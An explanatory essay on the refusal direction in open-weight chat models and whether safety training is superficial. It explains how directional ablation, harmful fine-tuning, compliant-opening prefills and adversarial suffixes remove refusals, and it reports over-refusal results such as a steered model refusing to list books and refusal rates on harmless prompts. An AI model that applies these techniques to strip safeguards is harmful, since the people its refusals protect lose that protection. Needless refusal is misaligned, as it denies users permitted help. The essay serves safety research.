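# Whether a removable refusal direction shows that safety training is superficial

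## What is the refusal direction, and what is disputed about it?

The refusal direction is a pattern in the internal activity of an AI chat model that controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers find it by comparing the model's activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones. Erasing the pattern while the model runs makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse, and adding the pattern makes it refuse harmless ones. The effect appears in many open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change.

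The finding started a dispute about safety training, the part of a chat model's training that teaches it to refuse. Some researchers argue that if such a small change can stop a model from refusing, safety training can have added little more than a shallow check and otherwise left the model unchanged. Others answer that a real decision can end in one compact signal, so removing that signal reveals little about what produced it.

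### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. Whether the reply opens with "I'm sorry" or "Sure" therefore depends heavily on the model's internal state at the end of the user's request.

The model computes its prediction through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most open-weight chat models. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of usually a few thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to look for the signals behind a behaviour.

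Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces the base model. A base model continues text but does not reliably answer the person who wrote it. Post-training is all later training, including the training to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models can already refuse, although researchers commonly assumed that refusal came from post-training alone. It also reports that the chat model's refusal direction carries over to the base model in two cases, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Post-training may therefore strengthen a tendency to refuse that began in pretraining.

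### What a direction is, and how to remove one

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and a point's position along it can encode one property, such as how positive a sentence's tone is.

To get a candidate direction for refusal, researchers run the model on a batch of harmful requests and average the activations. They do the same with harmless requests and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is a vector that points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Dividing it by its length gives a vector of length one, *r*.

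Directional ablation then sets the component of every activation along *r* to zero. For an activation *x*, the new activation is

x' = x − r(r·x)

Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results gives *r*·*x*, which measures how far *x* lies along *r*. Subtracting that much of *r* from *x* removes the part of *x* that lies along *r* and leaves the part at right angles to *r* unchanged.

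Suppose activations had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (7, 1) while harmless ones averaged (4, −3). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction *r* = (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request produces the activation (9, 2), its component along *r* is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (4.8, −3.6), which is close to the harmless average. The harmless average does not move, because its component along *r* is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. In real models too, harmless requests mostly have a component near zero along the refusal direction, and harmful requests have a large positive one. Ablation makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one along this direction but leaves the thousands of other dimensions unchanged.

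Researchers can also add a direction to the activations, which is called steering. In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

### The experiment that began the dispute

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, first tried to identify the individual components of the network that produce refusal, but found only a rough outline and little insight. They then turned to a simpler hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful request produce the same internal signal, and that this signal puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them.

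They tested both predictions on 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model had its own direction. To test removal, they used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of misuse, including disinformation and malware. They checked every reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a separate classifier model labelled its content as safe or unsafe. The classifier was needed because a model so damaged that it only repeated one word would pass the first check as not refusing, but its output would still count as safe. With the direction erased, refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers rose in both small and large models.

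To test whether the direction could induce refusal, the researchers added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The models refused these as well. Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful.

The researchers call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal because the models stop refusing harmful requests when they erase it and refuse even harmless ones when they add it. Both tests were needed, since erasing the direction might only have broken something else that refusal depends on, and adding it might only have set off an artificial trigger that plays no part in ordinary refusals. A signal of this kind mediates refusal, meaning that the causes of refusal act through it, so changing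 the signal changes whether the model refuses.

The direction has been shown to be "necessary" only for these models, these requests and this way of intervening. That does not rule out other directions with the same effect, and later studies, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), have found several. Calling the direction "sufficient" assumes the rest of the network is intact, since later layers still have to turn the signal into a written refusal.

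The paper also offers some evidence that models use the refusal direction when nobody edits their activations. An adversarial suffix is a string of odd-looking text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Arditi and colleagues found that when such a suffix works, the signal along the refusal direction is still strong over the words of the request but much weaker at the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. A random suffix of the same length weakens it far less.

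Removing the refusal direction left scores nearly unchanged on three standard tests of ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores were consistently lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. This may be because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that chat models learn to decline.

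### Two statements from the same researchers

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods" (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). Anyone who has a model's weights can remove refusal with a small edit, and the model stays useful afterwards. They described this edit as simpler and more efficient than removing refusal by fine-tuning.

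They were much more guarded about what the direction is. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient name and made no claim about what it represents. It might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for something that matches no human concept. They did not know how the network computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. They also allowed that a better method might extract a cleaner direction, and that larger or differently trained models might not show the same pattern.

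These statements are compatible, but the difference between them matters for explaining why erasing the direction stops refusal. If the direction stands for "harm", erasing it removes the model's own representation of the request as harmful, and the model complies because its later layers receive no signal of harm. If the direction stands for something like "refuse now", the representation of harm may survive elsewhere in the activations but no longer affect the reply. An observer who sees only that the model has stopped refusing cannot tell these cases apart. Refusal is brittle in both cases, in the sense that it takes little to break it.

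### The gate reading

On the gate reading, a chat model's knowledge, abilities and tendencies come from pretraining, and safety training adds a thin layer of control over them, so removing that control leaves a model that responds as if it had never had safety training.

The idea is older than the refusal direction. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small, artificial settings where they could follow what fine-tuning did to a network. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. Instead, the network typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which they called a "wrapper", and a little further training brought the hidden capability back. They warned that a developer could accidentally strip off a model's "safety wrapper" while fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose.

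The refusal direction looks to many like that wrapper in real chat models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, describes alignment after pretraining as "a shallow control on top of a deep model". *Refusal is redundantly distributed, not localized* (2026), a replication on a single Llama model, concludes directly from the removal result that safety training produces "a surface-level fix".

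The gate reading can be tested experimentally. If it is correct, removing the direction should stop the model from refusing and change hardly anything else. The edited model should respond to harmful requests much like a model that was trained to follow instructions but had no safety training. Comparing the network before and after safety training should show little change outside the gate. And because a crude cue can be enough to operate a gate, the signal need not draw on much of what the model has learned about harm or about right and wrong.

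### The decision reading

On the decision reading, the refusal direction carries the result of a judgement made in earlier layers. Those layers work out what the request is and whether it calls for a refusal, and they may use much of the model's knowledge to do so. They pass the result on as one compact signal. Erasing that signal stops the result from affecting the reply but leaves the earlier computation unchanged.

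*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short follow-up study co-written by one of the original researchers, describes refusal as a sequence of three steps. The model first computes whether to refuse, in its early and middle layers. It then writes the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, in the middle layers. Finally, it reads this signal in later layers and produces a refusal if the signal is strong. The 2024 experiments address the middle step and barely examine the first.

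The follow-up examined what raises the refusal signal in a small model, using three prompts chosen because they lay near the border between compliance and refusal. One asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and the unedited model answered it. The researchers searched the early layers for the features, or patterns that correspond to a recognisable concept, that would most strongly raise the refusal signal in later layers. When they added one related to infectious disease, the model refused, citing the danger of working with a pathogen. In these cases the signal depended on how the model interpreted the request, but three hand-picked prompts cannot establish how refusal works in general.

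Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe a similar chain in their Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced how a model processed a prompt that required it to assemble the word "bomb" from separate letters. Recognising the word activated features for bombs and weapons, which activated features for harmful requests and refusals. Those features made the model more likely to output "I", the first word of the refusal.

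If the decision reading is right, a model without its refusal direction should still represent a harmful request as harmful, and should be able to classify it that way when someone asks about the request instead of asking for help with it. Researchers should be able to find this assessment in the activations, separate from the refusal signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports a harmfulness direction that fits this description. Changing the earlier assessment should also change whether the model refuses, by raising or lowering the refusal signal.

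### Where the readings part

Some of the best-known results are consistent with both readings. Removing the direction should leave MMLU and GSM8K scores intact whether it is a gate in front of the model or a channel that carries a verdict, since neither has much to do with algebra or history. TruthfulQA scores should drop in both cases, because the benchmark's questions overlap with topics that models refuse. Both readings are also consistent with the removal's success. They differ on what determines the signal, what remains once it is gone, and how much of what remains came from safety training.

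One can accept part of the gate reading without accepting all of it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes the discovery of localised refusal components as evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but holds that this does not make safety as a whole an appended filter. Reblitz-Richardson regards the control as shallow but treats its inputs as a separate question, because a successful edit measures how easily refusal can be removed, and researchers need other experiments to find out what the refusal decision was based on.

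## What does it mean to call safety training superficial?

Researchers who call safety training superficial can mean at least five things: that it added little information to the model, that it changed only the first words of replies, that it is confined to a small part of the network, that it is easy to undo, or that it is disconnected from the concepts the model has learned. Papers often treat these claims as one, but each can be true while the others are false. Erasing the refusal direction directly tests only the claim that safety training is easy to undo and part of the claim about its location.

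### Five claims that can come apart

Training can add very little information and still change a model's replies from beginning to end. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to improve a 7-billion-parameter chat model's arithmetic, raising its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. A correct answer depends on the whole worked solution, so the training must have affected more than the opening words. The change was also spread across the network, because the method shares the 13 numbers across many weight matrices.

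*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. This doesn't show how the model chooses those tokens, and the choice could depend on a great deal of learned information. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million borderline requests until it opened with "I'm sorry" or "Sure" for exactly the same requests as a panel of experts would. The rest of each reply would follow from the opening, but choosing the right opening could draw on everything the model had learned from those million requests.

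Safety can also depend on a small part of the network and still be hard to remove. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identifies a sparse set of neurons (individual computing units) that strongly affect how safe a model's replies are. These neurons overlap heavily with the ones that make the model helpful, so disabling them would probably damage more than the model's refusals.

An ability that took extensive training to build can still be easy to destroy. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting just one of the billions of weights in Llama 7B leaves it unable to write coherent text. This doesn't show that the model's command of language is contained in that one weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, trained only weights of this kind, from 100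 to 8,192 of them, in two other models. Accuracy on school science questions fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, while training an equal number of randomly chosen weights improved it.

The comparison with refusal is imperfect, because deleting a super weight wrecks the whole model, while erasing the refusal direction leaves most abilities intact. This is evidence that refusal is separable from those abilities, but how easy the edit is doesn't show how much training went into refusal.

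As for the last claim, a model could be trained to refuse any request containing one of 100,000 memorised phrases. The list would take up megabytes, the network might store it across many layers, and removing it could be laborious. Yet the refusals would have no connection with what the model understands, so it would refuse a historian who quoted a threat containing a listed phrase but help an attacker who paraphrased the same threat.

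| Claim about safety training | What would test it | What erasing the refusal direction shows |
|---|---|---|
| It added little information | Finding the smallest update that gives a base model the same behaviour | Nothing directly |
| It changed only the first words | Comparing the model's predictions before and after training, at each position in the reply | Nothing directly |
| It sits in a small part of the network | Tracing which weights and layers refusal depends on | Refusal passes through one line in activation space |
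| It is cheap to undo | Measuring what it costs to remove refusal and keep other abilities | It is cheap for anyone who has the weights |
| It is disconnected from understanding | Changing how the model interprets a request and checking whether it still refuses | Nothing directly |

The result on location is partial because weights in any number of layers can write to the same direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and every token. Their experiment shows that refusal depends on this single direction, but not how many weights compute the activations along it or how many of those weights safety training changed.

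*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) finds that a model will often continue with a harmful answer if someone inserts a compliant opening, and infers that refusals do not come from a deep understanding of malicious intent. But its own measurements show that activations for harmful and safe requests are distinct before the reply begins, and that the distinction collapses only after the compliant opening. Losing the distinction during the reply is a different fault from never forming it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) more carefully describes the shallowness of the first words as closely related to a broader hypothesis about alignment, and leaves the deeper connection to future work.

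### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that broader hypothesis, suggesting that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The paper uses "alignment" to mean training a base model to be a useful assistant, of which safety is only one part. If the hypothesis is correct, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

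They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning (training by reward). Human judges rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers took this as strong support for the hypothesis.

The evidence on safety was much thinner. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model declining a toxic or malicious prompt. After training, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) later tested the LIMA recipe on a smaller base model, Llama 2 7B. Training raised the harmfulness score of its answers to harmful questions from 3.84 to 4.63, while the official chat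 version scored 1.00. Learning the format of a helpful answer plausibly made the model more helpful with harmful questions too.

An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, raised a related doubt about whether simple fine-tuning or prompting could ensure that replies were free of harm or deception. A commenter objected that the hypothesis was never about ensuring anything. The commenter was right about the hypothesis's wording. A model could owe all its abilities to pretraining and still refuse unreliably.

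### What the critics found

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on growing sets of examples and sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting improved little after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept improving with thousands more. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

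They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's replies in 84% of cases. The original evidence for the hypothesis was largely preference judgements, so some of LIMA's apparent success may have come from a style that made weak answers look good.

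In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert accepts that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put into the model, but he objects to calling the result superficial. Base models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning start to write long chains of reasoning, and their scores rise on a range of reasoning tests. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction in experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, where a little supervised training is enough to teach the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

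Chen and colleagues tested how much of post-training they could reproduce by changing only the output layer, which turns the network's final activation into a prediction of the next token. They froze the rest of base Llama 2 and trained this layer to imitate the chat version. The 7B model matched the chat version's harmfulness score of 1.00. In mathematics it made up only about half the difference, answering 14% of problems correctly, compared with 4% for the base model and 23% for the chat version.

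So safety was more superficial than mathematics in the sense of location, at least on a test of openly harmful questions. It was not small in the sense of information, because the output layer of Llama 2 7B contains about 131 million numbers. The result also doesn't show that safety was disconnected from understanding, because the new output layer took the base model's activations as input and could use whatever the model had learned about harmful requests in pretraining.

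### Task complexity

The critics could attack different claims under one name because the original hypothesis left "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a single quantity:

C(T at score d | model) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on task T, given the model's weights

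The task could be GSM8K, with the share of correct answers as the score. Without a model, a program would need rules for understanding English, planning a solution and doing the arithmetic to score 90%. If the program could use a good model whose weights didn't count toward its length, it might need little more than a prompt.

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks that would otherwise require a long program, a short one is enough given a pretrained model. The researchers saw no principled cutoff for "short" or for a high enough score, so they plotted the best score they could reach at each length. No general method can find the shortest program, so every length they report is an upper bound. Results can also depend heavily on the method. When Morris and colleagues trained their 13 numbers on worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning, the model reached only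 83%.

Earlier researchers had offered three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis, and each suggests a way to write a short program. Some had shown that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, so the program can contain compressed examples and the code to train on them. Others had adapted models by training a small number of parameters, which the program can store at 16 bits each. Others had used prompting alone, so the program can contain a compressed prompt. The three approaches can be compared by measuring the length of each program in bits. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and stored parameters at the longest.

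On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. With a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, the model reached 78.4%. By comparison, its pretraining used terabytes of text.

Some scores required far longer programs. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K result. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. On this account, post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach, although the developers had included training data for this test.

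Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and Lambert by making the target score part of the definition. A short program can reach a high score even if the last few points need much more information. They answer Chen and colleagues by rejecting the focus on the output layer, because training that layer alone gave neither short programs nor high scores. They also discuss Liu and colleagues, who compressed the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For SmolLM3, the compressed change would still take up 3 billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the maths dataset.

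These replies work partly by weakening the hypothesis. It no longer includes the claim that post-training teaches only style, so the finding that reasoning improves with more examples stands. It also now concerns only information and doesn't address location, difficulty of removal or understanding. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal. The researchers write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

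### Why 8 kilobytes to remove refusal is not 8 kilobytes to install it

Task complexity helps show what we can and cannot conclude from the small size of the refusal direction. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose that a chat model's activations have 4,096 numbers and that each number takes 16 bits. The refusal direction then takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. A program containing this direction and a few lines of code to erase it can stop the model from refusing. If the edited model reaches score d at answering harmful requests, then

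C(answering harmful requests at score d | chat model) ≤ about 8 kilobytes

Applied to safety training, the superficial alignment hypothesis concerns a different quantity:

C(refusing with good judgement at score d | base model)

Good judgement here means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including those that only sound harmful. The first number does not bound the second because both the task and the model have changed. The chat model already contains everything that safety training added, including whatever determines which requests raise the refusal signal, so a program that blocks the signal does not have to describe any of that. Similarly, a command that deletes a file is only a few characters long, however much the file contains.

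Installing refusal in a base model takes more than the same 8 kilobytes. The direction carries over to some base models, but adding it on every request also pushes harmless requests towards refusal. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* describes a way to make such steering selective by using a second vector as a switch. The system compares this vector with the model's current activation and adds the refusal direction only if the two are similar enough.

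The second number could still be small, because pretraining may supply much of the judgement. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. Chen and colleagues lowered base Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 1.29 with a few examples in the prompt and no training. So for openly harmful requests, a short program achieves most of what safety training does.

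A stricter standard might require a longer program. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the researchers reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused every harmful request when given a standard assistant prompt, but that many were "incompetent refusals". To estimate the second number, researchers would need a test that includes borderline requests and penalises needless refusals.

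### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, adapted the idea to safety. They start with a model that can carry out harmful requests. They propose that safety training teaches it to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard refusals to use.

They also proposed that safety depends on a small number of components. When they disabled parts of the network to see which abilities suffered, only 1.3% to 1.4% of its units proved critical to safety. They describe safety as relying on these units, which they distinguish from being constructed by them. The distinction matters because, as in the super weight example, removing a component can make a function fail even if that component contributes only a little to it.

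Even if a model makes only a binary choice about each request, the rule it learns for making that choice can be of any length. A criminal court also chooses between two verdicts, but the law it applies fills many volumes. The number of critical units is evidence about where in the model the choice is made, but it doesn't show how long the rule is.

*EvalSafetyGap* supports a more limited version of the claim, which it calls the shallow alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that some kinds of post-training change refusal more readily than they change a model's broader knowledge and reasoning. The paper finds evidence for this in selected models, but no evidence that post-training affects only style.

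Li and Kim went on to treat superficiality as a fault that better training could correct. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they argue that developers expect models to learn to judge safety implicitly, and that competing training goals dilute this judgement. Li and Kim therefore trained models to classify requests explicitly as safe or unsafe, and used the classification to guide the reply. The model can repeat this check as it writes, assessing both the request and what it has written so far. This made models considerably more resistant to attacks, with an overhead of less than a fifth.

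Their remedy keeps the binary choice between refusing and complying. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) challenges that choice for agents, which are models that take actions such as sending messages or changing files. A safe agent should accomplish what the user intended, stay within its authority and resist manipulation by attackers. Scoring an agent only on whether it refuses or complies ignores authority and merges the other two requirements into one bit. An agent that completes a legitimate task but also deletes files it had no permission to touch would count as complying. If this criticism is right, the binary hypothesis describes how models learn to refuse but leaves out much of what agents need to learn from safety training.

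## What other evidence suggests that safety training is shallow?

Results from erasing the refusal direction would be weak support for the gate reading on their own, because they all depend on the same kind of edit. Researchers have also compared chat models' predictions with those of their base models, undone safety training with a little more training, retrained single layers, and searched for the components that refusal depends on. Most of these experiments could have been done without knowing about a refusal direction.

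### The opening words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are now several generations old, on 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a test set covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Llama 2's chat version opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

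The researchers then wrote such phrases at the start of the base models' replies and let the models continue. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even with the least effective of the five phrases they tried, the rates fell to 16.4% and 14.1%. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely turns into help, so a base model predicts that a refusal will continue. A model could therefore score well on this test even if safety training had changed only the first few words of its replies.

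To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's at each position in a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · ln( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come at position *k*, and the result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "I" 10%, and the chat model does the reverse, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With probabilities of 75% and 25% instead, it is about 0.55.

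For this comparison, both models received a harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. This is stronger evidence for the gate reading than the refusal phrases are, because the gate reading predicts that safety training changes little behind the gate. However, the comparison only covers the models' predictions, and a model's activations can change without changing the next word.

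### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't push a model to learn anything deeper. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, those replies almost never contain a harmful opening to penalise.

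*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that once a reply begins with "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, so training has little left to correct. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions, which governs how much a training step can change them, is smaller than C√(2ε). Here C limits how strongly the model's output scores respond to its weights. For a probability above 0.98, the bound is 0.2C.

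The measured probabilities were much lower than this argument requires. After the first few tokens, two base Llama models gave the next token a probability of around 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is too loose to be useful. The researchers present the theorem as an idealised version of what happens, and note that 0.5 is high for text that could continue in many ways.

*A2D* (2025) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order. The difference from the base model was largest in the early steps of writing and shrank later, whatever order the model used. This suggests the pattern comes from committing to an answer early rather than from where the words appear in a sentence.

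These explanations make the result less useful for choosing between the gate reading and the decision reading, because the rest of a refusal needs little training no matter how the model chooses its opening.

### How easily the training comes undone, and a remedy

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. Safety was therefore easy to undo without searching for a refusal direction.

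Their main remedy was to teach the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 training examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal, and in about half of them they inserted up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. When they later supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. The success rate of adversarial suffixes on one test set also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0%. General helpfulness fell only slightly.

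Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the retrained model's safety, though often less effectively than before. So a model can be safe many tokens into its reply and still be easy to make unsafe through further training. The researchers wrote that safety depth "may be multi-dimensional", and named resistance to later training as another dimension.

A separate remedy limited how far fine-tuning could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its reply. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful replies in 4.6% of cases with the limit and 88.9% without it. This could protect a company that lets customers fine-tune its model through its own service. It offers no protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can fine-tune the model without the limit.

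### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

The refusal phrases made base models look almost as safe as chat models partly because every request in the test was harmful. A base model whose replies always start with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably also refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. A fixed opening contains no information about the request, so it cannot reproduce the ability to decide which requests to refuse.

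In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base version of Gemma 2 9B in several ways, then tested each resulting model on harmful requests and on 250 harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Trained to imitate example replies | 31.0% | 36.0% |
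| Trained on replies that first reason about safety | 7.9% | 0.8% |

The researchers trained both versions on the same prompts. Plain imitation made the model refuse more of everything, while training with reasoning made it much better at choosing which requests to refuse. If they had tested only harmful requests, both methods would have looked like progress. The benefit was less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, where the version trained with reasoning still refused 42.8% of the harmless requests.

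Qi and colleagues' result therefore shows that a short phrase is enough to stop harmful replies, but not that it can do everything safety training does.

### What the output layer can supply

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen and colleagues retrained only a base model's output layer because that layer works on one position at a time. It cannot bring in information from other tokens, so it can only make different use of what earlier layers have already worked out. If *W* is the original layer and *h* the final activation, the scores for the possible next tokens change from

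Wh to (W + ΔW)h

and training adjusts only ΔW. The researchers call whatever ΔW can learn "superficial knowledge".

The new layer was enough to make both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 safe on a test of 100 harmful questions. None of their replies received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 66% for the 7B base model and 80% for the 13B one. In Mistral 7B, the share of replies with that rating fell from 92% to 12%, while the official chat version's share was 6%.

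The new layer was not enough to match the chat version in mathematics or truthfulness. Averaged over the two Llama 2 models, it supplied 58% of the chat version's improvement in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA. When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model with the new layer set out the steps neatly and found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat version gave the correct total, $694. Most of the gap in truthfulness came from the 13B model, which reached 55% with the new layer, against 71% for its chat version. The 7B model reached 66%, against 68%.

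The new layer also removed nearly all of the difference from the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply, but much less later. This fits Qi and colleagues' account of where training has its largest effect.

Unlike a fixed refusal phrase, the new layer let the model keep answering mathematics questions, so the layer had learned to tell some requests apart. But a question about pastries is easy to tell from a request for help with a crime. The training and test questions also came from the same four collections, none of which was designed to test harmless requests that sound harmful.

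The experiment shows what an output layer could do, but not where Llama 2's own safety training made its changes. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* locates the refusal signal in the middle layers. A chat model may refuse because of changes in these earlier layers, even if a simpler change at the output would have had the same effect on this test.

### A small share of heads and neurons

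Researchers have also studied how many of a model's components safety depends on. Some looked at neurons, and others at attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

A different group gave three base models instruction training and then safety training (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*). They identified the neurons whose activity changed most during safety training. They then ran each model as it was before safety training, but at each token they replaced the activity of about 20,000 of these neurons with their activity in the safety-trained model. This recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score, although the neurons made up only 3% to 6% of the total. Replacing the activity of the same number of randomly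 chosen neurons had no effect.

This is good evidence that the effect of safety training passes through a small share of neurons. But the training method could only rescale neuron activity, so its effect was bound to appear there. The copied activity also reflected whatever the safety-trained model had computed about the request, so the experiment doesn't show that those neurons did the computing.

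Other studies report even greater concentration. According to *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that disabling between 0.2% and 3% of neurons could remove nearly all of a model's safety behaviour. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports individual neurons that control refusal in seven models. These neurons are separate from those that encode harmful knowledge. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B began to answer harmful requests when about 50 of its 1,024 attention heads were disabled.

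Kazemi and colleagues report that suppressing any one of the neurons they identified stops refusals. Each of these neurons is a weak point, like the super weight, but that doesn't mean it detects whether a request is harmful.

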